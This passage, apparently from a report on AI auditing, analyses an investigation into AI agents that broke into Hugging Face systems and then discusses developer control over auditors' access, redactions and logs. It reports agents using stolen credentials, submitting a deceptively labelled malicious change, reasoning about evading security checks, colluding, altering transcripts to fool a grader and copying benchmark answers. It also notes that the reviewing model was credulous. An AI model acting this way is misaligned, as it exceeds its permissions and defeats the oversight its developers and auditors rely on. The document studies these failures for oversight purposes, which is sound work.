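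The finding about motives is less certain. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader, whereas early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said that they had broken in to steal solutions. An analysis agent labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found an interest in the grader in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The team did not have time to inspect the labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

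Those labels alone would be a weak basis for correcting the earlier accounts. A better argument is that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers themselves, so they had little need to steal them, but they still had to get past the check they imagined.

The machine analysis did well where the team could compare it with known facts. The transcripts recorded roughly when each run began and ended but not when each action took place, so the team and its agents built a method to estimate the times. They tested it by hiding known times and predicting them. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was around 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. These tests somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, which makes them easier to predict. But OpenAI also supplied the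 true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes. The team had no comparable way to check conclusions about what an agent intended.

### A reader that makes excuses

The second weakness is bias. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem with the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous".

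In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, under a description that made it look like routine testing. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The team asked a second analysis agent, a copy of the same model, to review the episode. It suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the project's owner might have approved it too. The second review made the bias worse instead of correcting it.

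The bias probably distorts different findings in different directions. Wijk and colleagues suspect that they describe the agents' reasoning and deception too charitably, and that they may make the agents' coordination sound more impressive than it was. They report that agents very often reasoned about evading automated security checks but only rarely about deceiving people. The claim about deceiving people deserves the most doubt of any in the report, because it depends on judging what an agent meant, and the judge tended to interpret agents' behavior charitably. The team says it can't rule out much clearer cases of deception, especially if there were only a few.

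The account of how the agents organised themselves has better support, because the messages still exist and the team read many of them directly. It also includes evidence of poor organisation. One agent invited the others to veto a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds, and went ahead when nobody replied.

Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title as the full report, repeats that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The summary does not mention that an AI model did most of the reading, so anyone who reads only the summary misses the main reason to doubt this, the report's most doubtful finding. Greenblatt was not hiding the AI's role, since he had joked about it publicly and the summary links to the full report.

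### A reader that might deceive

The third weakness is that the method would not have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from deliberately misleading the team. The model accounted for about 5% of the activity in the attack and for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the broader set. In those transcripts, it had cooperated extensively with other agents on things it knew were out of bounds. In June, METR could not measure its abilities reliably because it cheated too often. Wijk and colleagues add that reading about agents that colluded might give the model the idea of colluding. They noticed no lying in its analysis but are "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred".

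Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the reading agents would try to sabotage the investigation, but he expects this will probably change with future models, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). His judgment of the current agents seems fair. The errors the team found look like carelessness, and the agents under investigation had shown little tendency to deceive people (although that finding also comes from the reading agents). But carelessness and deception can produce the same result. If a model leaves an incriminating passage out of its list, a person reading the list can't tell that it is missing, let alone why.

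A reading model from a different developer would not have been judging copies of itself. But it might have been just as credulous, and OpenAI would probably have had to let another company's system process its confidential transcripts. It would help against both carelessness and deception if people randomly chose and checked passages that the model did not select.

Greenblatt wrote on X that the main lesson is that nobody has good methods for understanding what a "swarm" of AI agents is doing and what it wants. He points out that the agents reading the transcripts were about as capable as the agents they were reading about. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading transcripts is easier than acting as an agent. Their argument works for refusals or copied answers, which an auditor can describe in advance, but it is much less reassuring here because the team did not know what it was looking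 for until it had read a good deal.

### What people could have read instead

Wijk and colleagues respond to such criticism by saying that a similar investigation by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They also think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. Both claims are plausible, and the first is beyond serious dispute given the figure of 65,000 hours. Wijk and colleagues admit they understand this incident less well than simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

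The team read many messages and parts of many transcripts, most of them picked out by its agents and some chosen at random. It could also have labelled a larger random sample before looking at the model's labels, which would have given an error rate for common behaviours. At 15 minutes per excerpt, three people could label about 140 excerpts in a 12-hour day. That would have taken a sixth of their time at OpenAI, and 15 minutes may be too little, since the team found passages hard to understand without a lot of context. A sample of 140 would also reveal almost nothing about rare behaviour. The team's decision to spend the day on other things is understandable, but as a result nobody knows how often its sweeps were wrong.

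Another objection, from the novelist Robin Sloan in *digital pantograph*, is that a model asked to read documents and answer questions returns only the answers, while a person who reads them also comes away with new questions. The investigation partly bears this out. A sweep for deception missed that agents had altered their transcripts. The team discovered the alterations while following up on that sweep, and only then wrote a new one to look for them. But when the team once told an agent to search the transcripts for anything interesting, it found some real conflicts between agents that the team had not asked about, although many of its claims did not hold up when checked. Models can apparently suggest new questions too, if people have time to discard the bad ones.

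More time would have helped with most of this. Shortly before the investigation, METR had described what a thorough one would require, and The Decoder reported that such an investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would run the models involved to see whether they misbehaved again in similar situations, and would search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. This team had six days, no access to the main model, and no mandate to ask how training had produced the behaviour, and it calls its answers preliminary.

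### When the record itself is unreliable

The agents had altered parts of the record in over 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 of them, so an auditor can't assume that a transcript is accurate even about what happened inside the test. In the invented login run, a careful reader discovers that the repair was copied because the transcript shows the agent searching the version history. If the agent could change that entry, careful reading would not be enough to discover the copying.

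The alterations the team found were small experiments that were easy to spot. The agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated grader, not people. The team looked for agents that had rewritten earlier parts of their transcripts and found none, although many had wanted to. Nothing suggests that altered records changed any of the main findings.

How reassuring this is depends on how well the search worked. The sweep that found the 96 missed several cases the team knew about from other work, so the true number is probably higher. A very successful alteration might also leave no trace. Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents had managed something so ambitious, there would also be moderately skilled cases, and they saw none. That argument is sensible, but it holds only if the same sweep would have caught the moderately skilled cases.

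Some records were incomplete even without interference, because software environments sometimes reset during a run and wiped part of the transcript. These resets erased the records of an estimated 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. One agent wrote in its chain of thought about seeing messages under its own name that it did not remember sending.

Before relying on a transcript, an auditor needs to know which system wrote it and whether the agent could get into that system. The auditor also needs a second record to compare it with. The message board was one such record here, but agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it by 19 July, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The team saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages, and considers it unlikely that they changed the board in any way that mattered. Hugging Face also kept its own records,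 and its statement that it locked the agents out on 13 July agrees with the transcripts. Those records did not come from OpenAI, but the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems too.

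## Who decides what auditors see and publish

OpenAI supplied nearly all the evidence for the Hugging Face investigation and had a say in what the three researchers could publish. Arrangements like this are normal in AI audits, but the developer's control varies a great deal. A developer can limit which questions an auditor investigates, which systems, documents and staff the auditor consults, and what the auditor publishes. It can also stop the auditor from telling readers that something is missing, which may do more harm than the omission itself, because readers who know about a gap can allow for it.

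Here are six arrangements from 2026, roughly in order from most to least control by the developer.

| Arrangement | What the auditor examined | Access | Developer's power over the text | Can the auditor say what is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Mainly the model's abilities, on METR's own tasks | The model, its raw chain of thought, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post | METR's post does not say |
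| METR and Redwood Research's pilot at OpenAI (July–August) | OpenAI's internal monitoring | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Broad summary only, and OpenAI could redact it | Not independently |
| Hugging Face investigation (July–August) | Seven agreed questions, over dates that OpenAI set | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Yes, in wording agreed with OpenAI, plus a general statement |
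| Apollo Research at OpenAI (from November) | Four claims, for agreed models and periods | Selected models, training data, records and staff | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, including the effect on its conclusions |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report (May) | Risks from four companies' internal agents | Internal models with raw chain of thought, unpublished company information | No veto, but each company decided which of its own secrets METR could disclose | Yes, in a general statement |
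| METR at Anthropic (from October) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | Yes, and whether it thinks the redactions justified |

### When the developer approves the text

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. The two sides had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It can freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that is now public.

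OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR discloses this in a footnote and tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

If the incidents OpenAI privately reported to METR had convinced METR that the model was dangerous, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion. This doesn't make METR's actual verdict false, since METR would hardly have written a reassuring verdict it didn't believe. But outsiders can't infer much from the lack of a warning, because they can't tell whether OpenAI blocked one.

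METR had also removed material from its earlier report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions in an online comment: details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. Nothing in the list appears to be secret, and METR could have included it in the report.

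### A long private report and a short public one

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for the pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the two worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The access was deep by the field's standards, but OpenAI received 61 pages while the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to this, and had also agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from the summary. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

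That rule fits poorly with what OpenAI told Reuters in October, in a story The Indian Express carried as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions, but in the pilot they could not. Readers of a summary therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had removed nothing or the most serious finding. Their only protection was that METR and Redwood could presumably have refused to publish a summary they thought misleading.

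Anthropic kept its equivalent exercise almost as private at first. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems, after which the company received a 26-page report. Only some METR staff saw a redacted version (METR, 2026), so most of METR could not check their colleague's work. Fuller disclosure can come later, as it did in May, when METR published more detailed findings from the exercise in its Frontier Risk Report.

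### How the Hugging Face terms shaped the report

The agreement for the Hugging Face investigation limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI chose the start date because a model first gained administrator rights over the agents' shared software store that day, and the end date because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues could not check whether an earlier model had gained such rights. The scope also excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had itself disclosed.

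Six of the seven questions resembled ones that METR had published in advance as suitable for such an investigation. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question is fair, since about a third of the benchmark's tasks are impossible, but it is also the one most likely to shift blame from the models to the test. The agreement left out three other topics on METR's list: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

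Wijk and colleagues could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw chain of thought more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, citing intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased other passages in curly brackets, so readers can at least tell which words are the agents' own. The difference matters most for claims about what an agent intended, because a paraphrase contains someone's interpretation. The AI model that found and explained many of these passages tended to interpret them charitably.

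OpenAI also gave feedback that went beyond redactions, and the researchers changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis in response. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian news report based on a Reuters story, incorrectly stated that OpenAI made these changes itself. The researchers say they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. I see no reason to doubt that, but a softer tone can make readers less alarmed without changing any claim, and a list of redactions would not show the change in tone.

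### What a redaction statement tells the reader

The first page of the Hugging Face report has what METR calls a redaction summary statement. It says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

When OpenAI removed something, the researchers tried to agree with it on how to describe the gap, and any agreed description went into the text. In the statement on the first page, the researchers say they know of no case in which OpenAI removed something important and the two sides could not agree on a description. This is useful because the researchers had seen the material before OpenAI removed it. The pilot's summary has no comparable statement.

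The statement's exception covers every gap that the report describes, so OpenAI may still have removed something important. One of those gaps concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model behind most of the attack. That information relates to the first of the seven questions the researchers had set out to answer: which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them internally or only for testing. Someone who read only the first page would not know about this redaction.

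The statement also doesn't cover information that the researchers never received. They can't judge the importance of a document they haven't seen, and a fact about an excluded topic, such as the agents' training, would be unlikely to matter to conclusions about other topics. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and the researchers noticed no sign of redaction. They did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication and did not confirm its claims.

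It is also unclear whether "important to our conclusions" includes evidence that only supports a conclusion. In the invented login run, an auditor who has read the transcript concludes that the model copied the official repair. Suppose the developer redacts the passages that show the copying but leaves the conclusion. The redaction doesn't change the auditor's view, so on one reading it was unimportant. But readers can no longer check the conclusion and have to trust the auditor.

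### How METR judges a redaction

METR has a more detailed method for the risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models. Anthropic gives METR the full text, removes some passages from the public version, and METR comments on the removals. METR applies four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gives in public.
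- Balance: whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether a redaction matters to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

In the first review that used these criteria, METR (2025) found the five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6 justified on balance. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted these labels, although one of the four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave "public safety reasons" for the fifth, and METR would have added operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

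This is much more informative than a single sentence, because readers learn how many gaps there are, where they are and whether the stated reasons hold up. However, the materiality criterion is narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only METR's disagreements. A hidden passage that was the main reason METR *agreed* with Anthropic would count as immaterial, even though readers would have good reason to want it. METR partly addresses this by adding that the redacted information had no large influence on its conclusions.

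The criteria also apply only to what Anthropic wrote in the report and then removed. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published what it said in private correspondence. Anthropic admitted in that correspondence that its experiments with suspicious side tasks had methodological problems. The admission was never in the report, so nobody had to redact it, and readers know about it because METR mentioned it.

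### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. Apollo's terms are the best documented. Mowshowitz quotes them at length from the two organisations' announcements. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developer:

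- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on the training incentives and another on the remaining claims, and will list the questions it could not assess. The claim that models have never attempted subversion in internal use will be the hardest to support. It depends on the claim about detectable reasoning, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if the auditors could not have recognised one. It also covers all internal use, but Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Unless those periods were chosen at random, finding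 no attempts in them is weak evidence about other periods.

Within those limits, OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because the information is technically difficult to provide. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from the reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI has agreed not to do either simply because a finding is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce because much of what Apollo might find about OpenAI's training would be both unfavourable and proprietary, and only OpenAI would know which was its reason for objecting. Apollo is better protected by its right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

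An unusual rule in Apollo's terms bars it from publishing anything based on discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and report it, subject to redaction. If Apollo had no access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but apparently it could not repeat what the engineer said.

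There are good reasons for such a rule, since employees can be wrong and an attestation puts the company itself on record. Readers got less from the checklist Anthropic completed for METR in 2025, because METR could not publish the answers. The rule's weakness is that Apollo can't request an attestation without revealing to OpenAI what it has heard. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, and any follow-up on confidential matters must go through the company, so its managers could often guess who had talked. An engineer who realises this may decide not to mention the monitoring system. In the 2025 review, by contrast, METR could contact volunteers and other employees privately.

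The other three agreements are narrower or still incomplete:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which the model learns by trial and error. It can set its own priorities within that run and sample the transcripts, intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have agreed only in outline on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
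- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results affect decisions to release a model.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal computations of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

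Infobae reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, unlike the public, will have the full reports and can speak to the assessors directly. The committee oversees these matters for the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Its access is a real check on OpenAI's managers, but the committee is still part of OpenAI.

### Publication without a veto

METR's Frontier Risk Report in May showed that four competing developers would accept a public report they could not veto. METR said the process involved more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations.

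Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits. According to Infobae, which quotes Anthropic's post in Spanish, the company can't veto publication but can require METR to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

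Accounts differ on whether METR is barred from seeing some of Anthropic's information or only from publishing it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says METR must redact customer data, privileged information and some architecture details, while NDTV and Infobae say Anthropic's staff will not share them. If METR only has to redact the information, it can still tell readers that a redacted passage about architecture mattered to its conclusions, which it can't do for a document it has never read.

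Anthropic's outside evaluators work at three levels, and METR is the only one at the highest. At the lowest, an evaluator makes a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is now at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. NDTV adds that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Because evaluators' rights differ so much, a reader of one of their reports needs to know which level its writers were on.

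Even at the highest level, the absence of a veto does not guarantee that readers will see the evidence. In November, METR published its assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even narrow categories of redaction can cover a great deal if the crucial facts fall inside them. But METR could tell readers about the redactions, so they can rely on the assessment a little less.

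Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR has comparable access but lacks the examiners' authority. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic under an agreement with the company.

### Why developers want control

Developers have serious reasons for wanting some control. Anthropic points out that some details of its safety work could help malicious actors, and that others, such as how much computation it uses, are commercially sensitive. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals. Possible safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator from working at two developers at the same time. Anthropic reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the evaluators learn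 how its models operate and build a working relationship with the company.

METR accepts part of this case. It considers it valuable for developers to share technical details in confidence, and very reasonable for them to check that a report does not reveal such details by accident. If auditors could publish everything they saw, developers would show them much less. Anthropic describes its own terms as a trade in which evaluators get deep access and, in return, give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions about risk.

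Trade secrets and evidence about risk are often the same facts. A source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The effective-compute estimates that Anthropic removed from its 2025 sabotage report are one example, because they showed how large a step the new model was. The training history of the model that attacked Hugging Face is another. An outsider needs both to judge whether the next model will be riskier, but both would also interest a competitor.

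These reasons can justify removing a fact, but they are much weaker grounds for forbidding an auditor to mention the removal. If an auditor wrote "OpenAI removed a passage about training that mattered to our second conclusion", a competitor would learn almost nothing, and readers would know to be careful with the second conclusion. An unpatched security hole might be an exception, because even a hint could help an attacker, but delaying the mention would solve that problem.

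### The September pledges and the November terms

Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought more control over publication in private than their public statements suggested. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But The Indian Express, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of those people said that by 8 October Anthropic had softened its position in talks with some evaluators. Anthropic responded that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

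Sam Altman had also pledged to match Anthropic on employee-level access, but Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements do not. They are short pilots, and OpenAI gives the assessors no access to its internal chat and limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

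He quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired and who saw the announcement as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three researchers had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and knew how such access worked in practice, though people may judge a company harshly after it fires them.

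OpenAI defends the agreements as a beginning. In an announcement quoted by ITPro, it said that further embedded engagements would follow in the longer term and that the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. They may well satisfy the accord, which gives no clear instructions on how to conduct the reviews. But they don't fulfil Altman's pledge of "employee-level" access on any ordinary reading of the term, since an employee can usually ask a colleague a question without the company choosing which colleague. Mowshowitz hopes the projects will lead to the access Altman promised.

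More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent reviews, wide access to models, and protection for auditors against retaliation by the companies. The day before Anthropic announced its three levels, METR published more specific proposals for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Apollo's terms at OpenAI provide much of this openness, but not private interviews with staff chosen by Apollo.

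## What is lost when the logs are withheld

Even auditors who can publish without a veto normally publish only conclusions, some figures and a few excerpts, while the logs stay private. Readers can follow the argument and check the arithmetic, but they can't examine the runs to answer their own questions.

### Five checks that need the logs

The most basic check is a recount, because careful people can get different totals from the same records. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI identified six message writers, while the researchers' AI reader had found three. Someone who saw only the lower total would have had no reason to question it.

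A person with the logs can also apply another definition of success to finished runs. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that a repair succeeds on SWE-bench Verified if it passes the tests that the fault had broken and doesn't break any others. METR (2026) took repairs by five models from Epoch AI's collection of finished runs and had software maintainers judge them, along with the original human repairs. METR found, without having to run any agents, that maintainers would have rejected many of the repairs that passed the tests.

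Logs also let people find behaviour that nobody was looking for. Kapoor and colleagues built their leaderboard to compare the accuracy and cost of agents, and found in the logs that some agents had used the wrong credit card to book flights. They published all their logs, about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, so other researchers can search them for behaviour the team didn't think of.

An auditor naturally quotes the most striking passages, and a reader can't tell whether a passage is typical or the only one of its kind. Someone with the logs can draw transcripts at random and count how many contain anything like it. The Hugging Face researchers did something similar during an audit, when they drew 30 agents at random to see how many had received work from the coordinator whose name they kept noticing. Outsiders can't check in this way whether the 30 quotations of the agents' reasoning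 in the public report are typical.

Logs can reveal faults in the harness or the grader. CORE-Bench asks agents to rerun the code behind scientific papers and report the results. Its grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's performance, according to Kirgis and colleagues. On the same benchmark, Mohl and colleagues found that an agent could fail for answering "light blue" when the answer key said "blue". Readers who see only the scores can't tell these grading errors from an agent's inability to do the task. They would need to compare the submitted answer with the grader's decision, so Kirgis and colleagues want logs to include the grader's input, rules and decision. Even that may not be enough, because some faults in the scoring code never show up in a transcript.

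### What "confirmed in 2% of runs" leaves open

Suppose an auditor scans 10,000 runs with a language model, has people check every flag, and reports that it confirmed cheating in 2% of runs. Those 200 cases are only the ones the scanner noticed. If the people made no mistakes, then:

true rate = confirmed rate / sensitivity

Mohl and colleagues measured sensitivities of 0.70 for GPT-5.4 and 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the models looked for leaked answers. If the scanner's sensitivity is 0.70, the true rate of cheating is about 2.9%, and the scanner missed 86 cases. If it is 0.42, the true rate is about 4.8%, and the scanner missed 276 cases, more than it found. Readers can't tell which is true unless the auditor publishes the sensitivity.

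The sensitivities are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4.6 goes down to 0.33, which would put the true rate at 6.1%. Readers can do the division if an auditor publishes the sensitivity, but they still have to trust that the auditor measured it on similar transcripts.

With the logs, an outsider could estimate the audit's sensitivity by reading a random sample of the 9,800 transcripts in which the auditor had confirmed nothing. A sample of 500 would contain about 14 missed cases if the sensitivity was 0.42, and about four if it was 0.70. Reading them at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours, which is a lot for a volunteer but not much for an organisation that intends to rely on the result.

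### How much run records help a reviewer

Two groups have measured what an AI reviewer gains from records of actual runs. Both were looking for faulty tasks, not misbehaving models.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that uses a language model to look for contradictions in a task's instructions, official solution, grading script and software environment. Many faults are visible from these files alone. For example, one task in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, told agents to list drugs in a chemical notation, but its grader searched for the drugs' names. Other faults are easier to see once an agent has attempted the task. For instance, a grader may reject a correct answer because its items are in a different order.

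The researchers tested five reviewing models on 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators had confirmed. Each model reviewed the files alone, then again with an agent's program, its result and the evaluation log. On BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, the models looked for 24 problems that human experts had independently corrected. There, the only added material was the agent's short summary of each run. The table shows how many defects each model identified exactly.

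| Reviewing model | ScienceAgentBench: files only | With programs and logs | BIXBench: files only | With summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 of 12 | 11 | 13 of 24 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| Found by at least one | 11 | 12 | 20 | 21 |

Mohl and colleagues cite a rise in recall (another word for sensitivity) from 83.3% to 91.7% in this study. That result is for Claude Opus 4.6, which found one more of the 12 defects. They attribute the rise to "full agent transcripts", but the added material was the agent's finished program and the evaluation records, not every step the agent took. The larger gains by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are better evidence that run records help. However, all 12 defects came from BenchGuard's own audits, so the test can't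 show how many defects no model would find.

On BIXBench, the summaries helped some models and apparently hurt others. Tu and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on how informative the records are. That is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in how people found the defects, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of summarising. With so few defects, some of the changes may be due to chance.

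The other, broader study, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used an AI agent to review tasks from 168 benchmarks. For eight of the benchmarks, it compared reviews of the task files alone with reviews that also used run records. The share of tasks flagged for a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, was on average 8.5 percentage points higher with the records.

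From the files alone, the agent flagged as major an average of only 53% of the major faults it flagged with the records. Some faults, such as answers that leak while the agent is working, emerged only from the records, though others, such as ambiguous metadata, were easier to see in the files. Reviewing the files does catch a lot, and Wang and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that it is already fairly reliable. But an auditor who had only the files would have missed nearly half of the major faults flagged with the records.

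Most of the extra faults that the agent flagged when it had run records appear to have been real. Human reviewers fully confirmed 92% of 25 major faults that it found with the records on SWE-bench Verified, and 73% of 56 that it found without them on a range of benchmarks. The benchmarks differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. Even with the records, the agent exactly identified only 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, independently corrected.

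Both studies probably understate how much an auditor of model behaviour loses without transcripts. An auditor can find a contradictory instruction in the task files, but those files don't record whether an agent deceived someone during a run.

### Faults that outsiders found in published logs

SWE-bench gives each agent an old copy of a software project. Those copies still contained the project's later history, including the official fix, and some agents looked up that fix, as the model does in the invented login run. Kirgis and colleagues credit the discovery to Kahn, Kreuk and colleagues, who reported it on the benchmark's public issue tracker in 2025.

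The benchmark's team had read many transcripts without noticing the loophole, partly because mostly newer models exploited it. People outside the team reported it, though it had been there since the benchmark appeared. The team said it affected only a small fraction of runs and changed the test software to remove the later history. CAISI's low count of such passes supports the team's claim that few runs were affected.

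Mohl and colleagues found the case of the memorised secret key in an existing dataset of other people's runs. They have also published a dataset of transcripts, along with their scanners, so others can dispute their grades.

These examples come from public benchmarks. Private tests may well contain similar faults, but only the people who hold the logs can look for them.

### Why auditors and developers keep logs private

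Publishing a test's logs can ruin the test. A transcript contains the task and often the solution, so later models may learn the answers in training and agents may find them online. The worry is realistic, since GPT-5 copied an answer on Cybench from a competitor's write-up. A good private test can take specialists months to build, and publishing its logs would force them to start again. The concern is much weaker for benchmarks whose tasks and answers are already public.

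Some logs would be dangerous to publish. If a model succeeds at a test of biological weapons knowledge, its transcript may contain working instructions, and even from a failed attempt a malicious reader may learn which approaches to avoid. Transcripts of hacking tests can reveal unfixed weaknesses in other people's software. Redaction helps less here than elsewhere, because the dangerous steps are usually the ones a reader would need to judge whether the model had the ability. This seems to me a conclusive reason not to publish such logs, but not a reason to withhold them from qualified experts.

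Privacy matters most when the transcripts come from real use. A simulated airline customer has no privacy to protect, but an agent working inside a company reads employees' messages and customers' files, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had access to other people's private projects. Removing names is not always enough, because the many small details in a long transcript may together identify someone.

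Developers also withhold logs to protect trade secrets. The harness and instructions can reveal how a company gets good results from its models, and a competitor could train its own model on the raw chain of thought. This reason is the most general of the four, since it applies even when the test is public and harmless. It is also the hardest for outsiders to assess, because the developer can cite it for almost any transcript.

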